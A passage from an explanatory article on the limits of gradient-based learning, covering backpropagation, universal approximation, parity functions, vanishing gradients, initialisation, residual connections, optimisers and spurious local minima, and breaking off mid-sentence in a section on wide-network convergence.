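# Can a Randomly Initialised Neural Network Learn Any Task by Backpropagation? The Limits of Gradient-Based Learning

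## What is the claim, and what does training a network involve?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and outputs one or more numbers, such as a score for "cat". To train the network, engineers set the weights to random values, feed in examples with known answers, and run an algorithm that changes the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to those answers. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs this way without anyone writing down a rule. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and large language models are all trained with some version of this procedure.

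The procedure has worked on so many unrelated problems that people have come to claim that a large enough network, starting from random weights, can learn any task that has a smooth measure of error. How much of this is true depends on what "learn" and "any" mean.

### How training works

A network consists of units joined by connections, and every connection has a weight. In the lecture slides *Neural Networks*, the computer scientist Shai Shalev-Shwartz defines a unit's computation in two steps. The unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection and adds up the results, then passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), written [z]₊, which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

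Units sit in layers, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of n ReLU units, the whole network is the formula

N(x) = u₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + u₂[w₂·x + b₂]₊ + … + uₙ[wₙ·x + bₙ]₊

Here x is the list of d inputs. The first unit multiplies them by its weights w₁, adds a constant b₁ (its bias), applies the ReLU, and sends the result to the output with weight u₁. The other units do the same with their own numbers. "The weights" usually means all of these numbers, biases included.

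Training requires a loss function, which measures how wrong the network is on one example. A common choice is the squared difference (N(x) − y)² between the output N(x) and the correct label y. In *Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz (2016) distinguishes the average loss over the training examples, which we can compute, from the average over all the examples the network might encounter, which is the one people care about. Shalev-Shwartz also assumes that the loss is differentiable, the "smooth objective" of the general claim, meaning that a tiny change in any weight changes the loss at a definite rate.

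The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. The new weights are the old weights minus η times the gradient, where η is the step size.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output backwards, so that a single pass gives the rate of change of the loss with respect to every weight. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes N(x) = u[wx + b]₊, with w = 1, b = 0 and u = 3, and is trained on one example, x = +1 with label +1. The hidden unit outputs 1 and the network outputs 3, so the squared loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. The rate of change of the loss with respect to the output is 2(3 − 1) = 4. The rate is 4 × 1 = 4 for u and 4 × 3 = 12 for the hidden unit's value. It is also 12 for w and b, because the sum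 inside the ReLU is positive and x is 1. A step of size 0.01 gives u = 2.96, w = 0.88 and b = −0.12, which lowers the output to about 2.25 and the loss to about 1.56. If the sum inside the ReLU had been negative, the rates for all three weights would have been zero and this example would not have changed them.

Averaging the gradient over millions of examples before every small step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the average from a few examples. The number of examples per step is the batch size, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate. In *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon consider batch sizes from one example to infinity. With an infinite batch, each step follows the population gradient, which is the gradient of the loss averaged over all possible inputs.

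The weights also need starting values, and these must differ from unit to unit. If two hidden units start with the same weights, including the same weight to the output, they compute the same number on every input. Backpropagation then gives them the same gradient, so they stay identical throughout training. If all the hidden units start out alike, the course notes *Fitting and initializing neural networks* point out that the network can depend only on one linear combination of the inputs, so a thousand units can represent no more than one could. Starting every weight at zero is worse still in the ReLU network above. Each hidden unit outputs zero, which makes the gradient for its output weight zero, and the zero output weight makes the gradients for its input weights zero, so none of these weights ever change.

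Random initial weights break the tie between units in a layer. The size of the weights also matters. The textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* describes a deep network with weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Its signals grow so large that the numbers overflow after a single SGD update. Standard initialization methods therefore draw smaller weights in wider layers.

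In the general claim, random initialisation means drawing the weights from a fixed probability distribution that does not depend on the task. Without that condition the claim would be trivial because, as Abbe and Sandon observe, somebody who already knows the function could set the weights to compute it and skip the training.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Ilya Sutskever. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalled meeting Sutskever just before Sutskever and others started OpenAI. One of the first things Sutskever said was, "The models, they just want to learn."

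The remark described something Amodei had already seen in work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where adding layers, data and training time to a network had improved it in very regular ways. Amodei later saw the same patterns in the video game Dota and in robotics. The remark came with the conditions that the network has good data and enough room, and is not set up badly in numerical terms. Amodei also told Patel that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why more computing power and data help so smoothly. Progress could stall, Amodei said, because a network that learns to predict the next word might learn mostly what is common in the text, while the rare words that matter for expert programming are lost in the noise.

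In early 2026, Amodei still held the hypothesis he had stated in 2017. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that clever techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot, including computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that can "scale to the moon". He added that language models "literally start as random weights", unlike a human brain, which evolution has wired in advance.

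Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a stronger claim in *The Intelligence Age* (2024). He described deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as an algorithm that "could really, truly learn any distribution of data" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*). In the same sentence, he extended the claim to the underlying rules that produce the data.

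These reports draw on the experience of people whose bets on scale have succeeded, but that experience comes from speech, games, text and other tasks that somebody had a reason to try. It is strong evidence that gradient descent works on a wide range of such tasks and much weaker evidence about "any distribution", which literally includes every rule a mathematician could write down. Amodei's list of conditions is also so long that almost any failure could be attributed to an unmet condition, so testing the claim requires defining success in advance.

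### Four readings and three kinds of error

Call the rule that generates the labels the target function. "A network can learn it" may then mean any of the following.

1. Representation: some setting of the weights makes the network compute the target function.
2. Fitting: training finds weights that give the right answers on the training examples.
3. Generalisation: training finds weights that also give the right answers on new examples, because the network has learned the rule.
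4. Feasibility: training manages this in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

A family of models may be able to express a function that its training procedure cannot learn, as the online note *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), from Notebooks, points out. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, and *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) notes that weights with zero training error then exist for any data that is not degenerate. Their existence does not explain why gradient methods find them from a random start. Even when training finds such weights, the network may have only memorised its examples and be useless on new ones. Learning must also take a feasible number of steps. With d = 100 inputs, a procedure that takes d³ steps needs a million, while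 one that takes 2ᵈ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to ever finish.

If "any task" means any function whatever, no learner can generalise, whether or not it is a neural network. Shalev-Shwartz (2015) states the standard "no free lunch" theorem, which says that a learner that rules out no function in advance needs a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. If each input consists of d values that are either +1 or −1, there are 2ᵈ possible inputs. The learner needs so many because, when every function is equally possible, the labels already seen carry no information about the labels not yet seen. The claim is therefore only worth arguing about for tasks with some structure that a learner could exploit.

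Learning theory splits the gap between a trained network's loss and L*, the lowest loss any predictor could reach, into three parts. The approximation error is the gap between the best network of the given design and the best predictor of any kind. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, writes it as inf L(h) − L*, where L(h) is the average loss of network h on new examples and the infimum (in effect the minimum) is over all settings of the weights. The estimation error arises because training uses only a sample of examples, and the network that does best on the sample is not quite the one that does best on new examples. The optimisation error is the gap between the network that training finds and the one that does best on the sample.

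### What a network can represent

Representation concerns only the approximation error, and mathematicians settled the question decades ago. Their answer, as the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* puts it, is that neural networks "can compute any function at all".

The exact statement is the universal approximation theorem, which the textbook chapter *The Universal Approximation Theorem* credits to Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989). If the activation function is continuous, bounded and not constant, then for any continuous function f on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network N with one hidden layer such that N(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x of the cube. Later versions require only that the activation function be continuous and not a polynomial, so they also cover the ReLU.

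The theorem does not limit the number of units, which can be enormous. Suppose the input x is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. For any particular input v, the unit [v·x − (d − 1)]₊ outputs 1 when x equals v and 0 otherwise, because v·x is d when the two lists agree and at most d − 2 when they differ anywhere. A network can compute f exactly by having one such unit for each of the 2ᵈ possible inputs, with the unit's output weight set to the desired answer f(v), which makes the network a lookup table.

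No network design avoids this for arbitrary functions. There are 2 to the power 2ᵈ ways of assigning +1 or −1 to the 2ᵈ inputs, and a network with W weights, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2 to the power 32W settings. To cover every function, 32W must be at least 2ᵈ, which for d = 100 means about 4 × 10²⁸ weights. Assuming the target is smooth helps only partly. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that approximating every function of smoothness r (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay bounded) to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, for any method whose parameters vary continuously with the function.

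Nearly all of those functions are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn, however. The useful result concerns functions that a reasonably fast program can compute. If a program computes a function in time T, then a network of size of order T² computes it too; the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* and Abbe and Sandon both state the theorem. The idea behind it is to write out the program's run as a grid. Each row is the machine's memory at one moment. In T steps the machine can touch at most about T memory cells, so the grid has about T rows and T columns. Each cell depends only on a few neighbouring cells in the row above, and a handful of units can compute any rule with so few inputs. Stack the rows as layers, and the result is a network of depth about T and size about T². A program that takes d² steps becomes a network of about d⁴ units, which is large but polynomial.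 (The correspondence also lies behind the hypothesis that training is a kind of search for programs.)

So the claim holds if it means that a network can represent any function, though the network may need to be exponentially large. Polynomial size is enough for any function that an efficient program can compute. For these functions, the number of examples needed to keep the estimation error small is also polynomial, of order T² according to Shalev-Shwartz. If we could always find the network that best fits those examples, every efficiently computable rule would be learnable from a reasonable amount of data.

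That leaves the optimisation error. Abbe and Sandon note that finding the best-fitting network is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it in every case unless P = NP. Gradient descent may still work in practice, since the cases people meet may be far easier than the worst ones. But given this hardness, a theorem about what networks can represent cannot prove the general claim by itself.

### Parity, a function that is easy to represent

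One family of functions, the parity functions, recurs throughout the debate. Given a set S of k of the d inputs, the parity function on S is the product of those inputs. Each input is +1 or −1, so the product is +1 when the number of −1s in S is even and −1 when it is odd. Changing any single input in S flips the answer, and the inputs outside S have no effect.

With k = 2 the function is x₁x₂, and a network with no hidden layer cannot compute it. Such a network computes a + bx₁ + cx₂ and outputs the sign. Its values at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2a, and so do its values at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The first two values should be positive and the other two negative, so 2a would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made such limitations famous in their 1969 book on the perceptron, an early network without trainable hidden layers.

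One hidden layer cures the problem. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which can only be 2, 0 or −2. Then

x₁x₂ = [s]₊ + [−s]₊ − 1

At s = 2 the right-hand side is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. At s = 0 it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and at s = −2 it is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so two ReLU units and a constant are enough to produce all three values.

The same idea works for any k, because parity depends only on the sum s of the inputs in S. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, write out a network with k + 1 ReLU units that computes it exactly:

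N(x) = [k + 1 − s]₊ + Σ 4j(−1)ʲ [k + 1 − 2j − s]₊, with j running from 1 to k

If m of the inputs in S are −1, then s = k − 2m, and the bracket for j becomes [2m + 1 − 2j]₊. That unit is silent until m reaches j. Each further −1 therefore switches on one more unit, whose output weight is just large enough to turn the total around. For k = 3 the output weights are 1, −4, 8 and −12:

| Number of −1s in S | Values of the four units | Weighted sum | Output |
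|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3 − 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 − 12 + 8 | +1 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 | −1 |

Parity on 100 inputs thus takes 101 units, whereas the lookup table would take 2¹⁰⁰. The weights are also modest in size, since Shoshani and Shamir bound the length of the whole weight vector by 6k^(3/2). But whoever builds this network has to know S, because the units must ignore every input outside it, and a learner that sees only examples has to discover S.

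### What smoothness guarantees

The general claim assumes that the objective is smooth. Most networks in use do not strictly meet this condition, because the ReLU has a corner at zero. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* lists this lack of smoothness among the reasons why training is hard to analyse. The corner causes little trouble in practice, because programmers set the slope there by convention, usually to 0, and the computation continues.

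A more serious problem is that smoothness ensures only that a gradient exists, not that it carries usable information about where the solution lies. For example, the loss 1 − exp(−θ²/2), with a single weight θ, is smooth everywhere, and its only stationary point is the minimum at θ = 0. At θ = 10, however, the gradient is 10 × exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Starting there with a step size of 1, gradient descent would move in the right direction at every step but need about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps to get anywhere near the minimum.

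Gradient descent also fails on parity when S is hidden and large. Shoshani and Shamir consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a loss that rewards agreement with the labels. They prove that the gradient is exponentially small in k at nearly every random starting point, even though some weights compute the function perfectly.

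## Why do deep networks sometimes fail to train on easy tasks?

A gradient can also be tiny for reasons unrelated to the task. Backpropagation multiplies one rate of change for every layer, and a product of many numbers tends to be very small or very large. Deep networks therefore used to fail on problems that a shallower network, or even random guessing, could solve. Engineers have since found fixes for most of these failures, which are easy to mistake for limits on what gradient descent can learn.

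### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The simplest deep network is a chain of layers with one unit each and no activation function, so the output is the input times w₁, times w₂, and so on. If there are 100 layers and every weight is 0.9, the output is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, times the input. If every weight is 1.1, the output is about 14,000 times the input. The gradient of the output with respect to any one weight is the input times the product of all the other weights, so it shrinks or grows almost as much. With weights of 0.9 the network barely changes during training, and with weights of 1.1 a training step of ordinary size overshoots by a large amount.

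Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis on recurrent networks. These networks apply the same layer at every step of a sequence, so a sequence of 100 steps behaves like a network of 100 layers. As Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), each step backwards multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. The usual activation function was then the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 0.25. With weights of 1, less than a millionth of the signal remains after ten steps. Larger weights do not generally help, because they push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A larger learning rate does not help either, because it magnifies recent and distant influences equally.

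Some of the tasks used to study this problem were very easy. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber repeatedly drew all the weights at random until a network classified every training sequence correctly. This solved many of the published test problems faster than the algorithms proposed for them. Their remedy was a memory unit connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no S-curve, so the gradient is multiplied by 1 at each step. With extra units to control when the memory is written and read, their network could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

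### The scale of the starting weights

In ordinary layered networks, the scale of the random starting weights largely determines how much each layer shrinks or amplifies the signal and the gradient at the start of training. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, examined the common practice of drawing each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of incoming connections. These weights have variance 1/(3n), so as long as the units respond almost linearly, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n × 1/(3n), or one third. They proposed a variance of 2 divided by the total number of incoming and outgoing connections, a compromise between preserving the signal in the forward pass and preserving the gradient in the backward pass.

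They tested the new scale on small images containing one or two simple shapes, which the network had to name. In a network with five hidden layers and tanh units (tanh is an S-curve centred on zero), the error rate fell from 27.15% to 15.60%. A sigmoid network got 82.61% wrong. The outputs of its last hidden layer soon fell to the flat bottom of the sigmoid curve, where little gradient could pass back through the layer. On handwritten digits, the new scale lowered the tanh network's error only slightly, from 1.76% to 1.64%.

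ReLU units need a different scale, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Let y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ be the sum inside a unit whose bias starts at zero. If the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero, the variance of y is n × Var(w) × E[x²], where E[x²] is the average squared input. Each x is itself the ReLU output of a sum y′ in the previous layer. Because y′ is symmetric around zero, the ReLU removes half of its average square, so E[x²] = ½Var(y′). Putting the two together gives

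Var(y) = ½ n Var(w) × Var(y′)

The signal keeps its size when ½ n Var(w) = 1, where n is the number of incoming connections to a unit, so the weights should have variance 2/n. For a unit with 1,000 incoming connections, that means a standard deviation of about 0.045. Almost the same rule applies to the gradient in the backward pass, since the slope of the ReLU is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, but n is then the number of outgoing connections.

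If the weights had variance 1/n instead of 2/n, each layer would halve the signal's variance, and 30 layers would reduce it about a billionfold. When He and colleagues trained a 30-layer image classifier from each scale, the network with variance 2/n learned, while the one with variance 1/n stalled completely. They also analysed a well-known earlier network with ten convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image). Setting the weights' standard deviation to 0.01 in every layer, as was common, would make the gradient reaching its second layer about 17,000 times smaller than their rule would. In a 14-layer network that could train from either scale, however, the choice of scale hardly affected the final error rates, which were 33.82% and 33.90%.

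The derivation treats quantities as independent that are only roughly so, but Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, later proved the rule without such shortcuts. It still has a weakness. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) splits the variance into differences between inputs and differences between random draws of the network. In a wide, deep ReLU network with variance 2/n, the total stays constant but the part due to the inputs fades with depth. The signal arrives at full strength, yet it is nearly the same whatever the input. (The shape of the starting distribution and its effect on what a network learns are separate matters.)

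### Normalisation and shortcut connections

A good starting scale can also be lost after the first step, because training changes the weights. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a method that corrects the scale throughout training. For each unit, the method takes the values it produces on the current batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one trainable number and adds another, so the network can still represent what it could before. Doubling all the weights into a unit has no effect on its output, since the division cancels the doubling. Backpropagation has to take this normalisation into account. When Ioffe and Szegedy computed the averages outside the gradient step, the network's parameters grew uncontrollably. When the gradient included the normalisation, training could take much larger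 steps, and an image classifier matched the accuracy of the unnormalised version in 14 times fewer steps.

Even with normalisation, adding layers can make a network fit its training data less well. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) compared classifiers with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The deeper network did worse, even on its own training examples, so overfitting could not be the reason. It was expressive enough to do at least as well, because it could copy the 18-layer network and pass the signal unchanged through its other 16 layers. Gradient descent did not find that solution or anything as good, even with three times as many steps.

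The remedy was to add a shortcut around every pair of layers, so that the pair computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). To pass the signal on unchanged, the layers need only push F towards zero. The shortcut also adds 1 to the slope. If F has a slope between −0.01 and 0.01, a hundred such blocks in a row multiply the gradient by something between 0.37 and 2.7, whereas without the shortcuts they would multiply it by at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. The ImageNet error rates were:

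| Layers | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

He and colleagues thought it unlikely that the shortcuts worked by fixing vanishing gradients, because their plain networks already used batch normalisation and had gradients of healthy sizes. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not explain why. On a smaller image collection, a network with shortcuts and 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%, though it did worse on new images than one with 110 layers. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes another way to train deep networks quickly, which uses neither shortcuts nor normalisation layers.

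Large language models rely on shortcuts too, and altering them can bring the old problem back. A recent design called hyper-connections replaces the single shortcut with several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer using a trainable matrix. The signal then passes through a product of matrices, just as it passes through a product of weights in the 100-layer chain. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of this kind with 27 billion weights, described in *mHC*. The product amplified signals by up to 3,000 times, and the loss surged around step 12,000. The team fixed the problem by forcing every mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with rows and columns that sum to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so the average signal across the streams stays constant at any depth. The repaired design took 6.7% longer to train.

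*Motif 3* (2026) reports a related fault in another large model that used the repaired design. A different part of the design could scale each layer's contribution by a factor of up to 2, and extreme values built up over many layers. *Motif 3* kept the limit at 2 early in training and then gradually lowered it to 1.

### Badly conditioned problems

Training can also be slow when no signal vanishes. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), where a and b are weights. This loss is a bowl, steep along a and shallow along b. Gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 100η at each step, so any step size η above 0.02 makes a grow without limit. At η = 0.01, a reaches its optimum of 0 in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is called the condition number, and the number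 of steps grows in proportion to it.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed how strongly this number can depend on the architecture. The network was given the heights of a curve at 100 evenly spaced points and had to report where the slope changed and by how much. Each curve was made of straight pieces, with three random changes of slope. The exact answer is the second difference, f(t−1) − 2f(t) + f(t+1). For the heights 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, it is 2 − 6 + 2 = −2 at the peak and 0 at the other interior points.

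A single fully connected layer, with 100 × 100 weights and no activation function, can compute this, and so can a convolution with just three weights. The loss is convex in both cases, so there are no false minima. For curves with n points, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the condition number grows at least as fast as n^3.5 for the fully connected layer and, under mild assumptions, at least as fast as n³ for the convolution. Ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about ten million and one million at n = 100. In the experiments, the fully connected layer was still inaccurate at the corners after a long run, while the convolution became accurate sooner.

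The n³ arises because neighbouring heights are almost equal. The sum of three neighbours is typically as large as the curve is tall, so its average square is of order n². Their second difference, which is the direction the weights have to learn, is zero except at the few corners, so its average square is of order 1/n. Multiplying each triple of heights by a 3 × 3 matrix, calculated from the data, gave all directions the same average size. The condition number fell to about 1, and the number of steps no longer depended on n. Doing the same for the fully connected layer would take a lot of computation, since it needs a 100 × 100 matrix. A larger model, made of two three-layer networks trained to compress the curves and rebuild them, still missed the fine detail at the corners.

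### What adaptive optimisers repair

Adaptive optimisers are designed to correct the scale automatically during training. The most widely used, Adam, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. This helps when gradients are small but point the right way. On the loss 1 − exp(−θ²/2), where plain gradient descent got stuck at θ = 10, dividing the gradient by its own size would give steps of length 1 and reach the minimum in ten steps. Glorot and Bengio had already tried a separate step size for each weight. It helped a network with the old starting scale, though less than the better scale did, and combining the two worked better still.

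Separate step sizes do little for the curve problem, however, because all three inputs to the convolution have about the same typical size and the slow direction is a combination of them. Muon, a newer optimiser that many language model developers now use, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that all the directions in which the matrix can act receive steps of about equal size. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, report that Muon often beats Adam but is prone to sudden jumps in the loss and to weights that grow without limit. Their version reduces only the directions that exceed a threshold, which kept training stable at settings where other versions of Muon diverged.

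This kind of instability is still common in large runs, and finding its source takes trial and error. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the loss sometimes jumped and never recovered during the training of MIST, a family of chemistry models. Networks with fewer than ten layers never had these jumps, and smaller starting weights did not prevent them. The jumps stopped when the researchers normalised the signal before each layer and made the optimiser forget old gradient sizes sooner.

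The theory of step sizes is also incomplete. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds 2/c, yet *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that some optimisers operate well beyond the corresponding limit in real networks. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rising loss is not always a bad sign, because increasing Muon's step size partway through training could raise the loss at first and still leave it lower at the end. No optimiser is best at everything. *OmniOpt* (2026), a benchmark covering quality, efficiency, stability and robustness, found that optimisers strong on one measure can be weak on another.

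### Flat activations

If a gradient is exactly zero, no optimiser can make it useful by rescaling it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built such a case from a staircase function u, which has 55 steps and rounds a number down to the nearest value in a known list. The label for input x was u(v·x + b), and the learner had to find the hidden weights v and the constant b. Because u is flat except at its jumps, the gradient is zero at almost every setting of the weights.

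They first tried three ways to make gradient descent work. Replacing the staircase with a smooth approximation made training slow, and a poor starting value for b could make it fail. A four-layer ReLU network trained to predict the labels directly found a reasonable solution but was inaccurate around the jumps. Treating each step as a separate category blurred the boundaries between steps.

The fourth method kept the staircase and changed the update. By the chain rule, the gradient is the average of (prediction − label) × (slope of u) × x. The "forward-only" rule, from earlier work by other researchers, leaves out the slope. It works because a staircase never goes down, so if the prediction is too low, v·x + b must be too low as well, and the update raises it. This method gave the most accurate results, after 5,000 steps compared with 10,000 for the others. It has been proven to converge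 for a single layer if u has a limited slope, but a staircase with sudden jumps does not. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left deeper networks to future work.

### What rescaling cannot repair

The examples contained enough information to solve the staircase problem, and only the slope term removed it from the gradient. Similarly, in the other failures, training could find a solution from the same data after a change to the weights, the architecture or the update rule. Engineers have largely removed vanishing and exploding signals from standard designs, although a new design can reintroduce them. They have reduced bad conditioning but not eliminated it, because the exact correction for a large layer takes too much computation. Designers can usually avoid flat activations because they choose the activation function.

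None of this helps when the gradient, even if computed accurately, is almost the same whichever function generated the labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that this happens with hidden parity for every differentiable architecture, including those with shortcuts and normalisation. Scaling up the gradient doesn't help, because the part unrelated to the target grows by the same factor.

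## Does gradient descent get stuck in bad local minima?

Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so it could get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. A local minimum is spurious if a lower loss exists elsewhere. Spurious minima were for a long time the main theoretical objection to training networks by gradient descent, and the objection was partly justified.

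### Finding the best fit is hard in the worst case

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a network with d inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights classify every example in a given labelled list correctly is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-complete problem, and a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for all of them.

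The proof turns another NP-complete problem into a training set. In that problem, we have some objects and a list of groups, and must divide the objects into two camps so that no group lies entirely in one camp. Take objects 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Give the network one input per object and the following examples:

- (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), one for each object, with the label −
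- (0,0,0), with the label +
- (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), one for each group, with the label +

Each hidden unit draws a flat boundary that cuts some of the − points off from the origin, and the objects it cuts off form one camp. If a unit cut off both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), it would also cut off their sum (1,1,0), which has to be on the + side. A group therefore cannot lie in one camp, and weights that fit the examples reveal a valid division, here {1, 3} and {2}. (Six further examples rule out other ways of combining the two hidden units.)

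This result applies to every training method, but only to the worst training sets. It also depends on the network being small. Blum and Rivest showed that, for a variant of the network that is just as hard to train, a single unit can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. Training that larger model takes polynomial time.

The same is true of ReLU networks. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even with only two inputs, and even if the task is just to decide whether a perfect fit exists. But their proof applies only when the network has fewer hidden units than training examples. With at least as many units as examples, a perfect fit always exists, provided no input has two different labels.

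*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) shows how to construct a network with 2n + d weights that fits any n distinct examples in d dimensions. We choose a direction a along which the examples have different positions, and number them so that a·x₁ < a·x₂ < … < a·xₙ. Hidden unit j computes max(0, a·x − bⱼ), with bⱼ between the positions of examples j − 1 and j. Example j then activates only the first j units, so we can set the output weights in order, fitting each example without changing the output for earlier ones. The weights consist of d numbers for a, n biases and n output weights. So NP-hardness does not prevent large networks from fitting the data, although gradient descent does not find the weights this way.

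### Spurious minima in small networks

Worst-case hardness does not show how often gradient descent gets stuck on ordinary problems. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) tested a problem that looks easy. The target function was a small network, the sum of several ReLU units whose weight vectors were perpendicular and had length 1. They trained a network of the same form to imitate it, using the exact population loss for normally distributed inputs, so a shortage of data could not cause any failure.

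They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each size. When a run stopped at a loss clearly above zero, they used exact arithmetic to prove that a true local minimum lay within a tiny distance of the stopping point. Such minima exist for every size from 6 to 20 units. In the six-unit case, five of the trained units each nearly matched a different target unit. The sixth had a weight of −0.60 where the remaining target unit has 1, and the other five each had a weight of about 0.31 in that direction, which compensated for the error. Every small change from there increased the loss.

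The share of runs that got stuck rose quickly with size, but a little spare width made a large difference:

| Units in the target | Same number of trained units | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

With 20 units in both networks, 94% of the runs failed. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later proved part of what the table suggests. For several infinite families of these minima, adding one or two units turns each minimum into a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. The qualification "large enough" in the general claim matters here, because a network just big enough to represent the target often fails to learn it, while a slightly bigger one usually succeeds.

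### Networks without activation functions

Deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions, have no spurious local minima under squared loss, even though multiplying the layers together makes the loss non-convex. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of such a network is global and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof by showing that each local minimum of the deep network corresponds to one of a shallow network.

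The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and the loss ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is zero only where ab = 1, which is optimal, and at a = b = 0. The second point is a saddle, because setting a = b = s gives a loss of ½(1 − s²)², which is about ½ − s² for small s. The loss curves downwards in that direction, and gradient descent leaves quickly once it is slightly off the saddle.

With three weights and the loss ½(abc − 1)², setting all three to a small value s gives a loss of about ½ − s³. The point at zero is still a saddle, but the loss has no downward curvature there, only a much weaker downward slope nearby. Kawaguchi proved that deep linear networks with three or more weight matrices have saddles of this flatter kind. So training can be slow even when there are no bad minima.

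Deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, however, so they cannot compute even the parity of two inputs. The best-known guarantee for networks with ReLUs applies when they are very wide.

### Very wide networks reach zero training error

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that gradient descent can fit any training set whose inputs are distinct. Suppose there are n examples, scaled so that each input has length 1, and any two inputs are at least a distance δ apart. The network has L hidden layers of m ReLU units each and a single output. The starting weights of the hidden layers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/m. If the width satisfies

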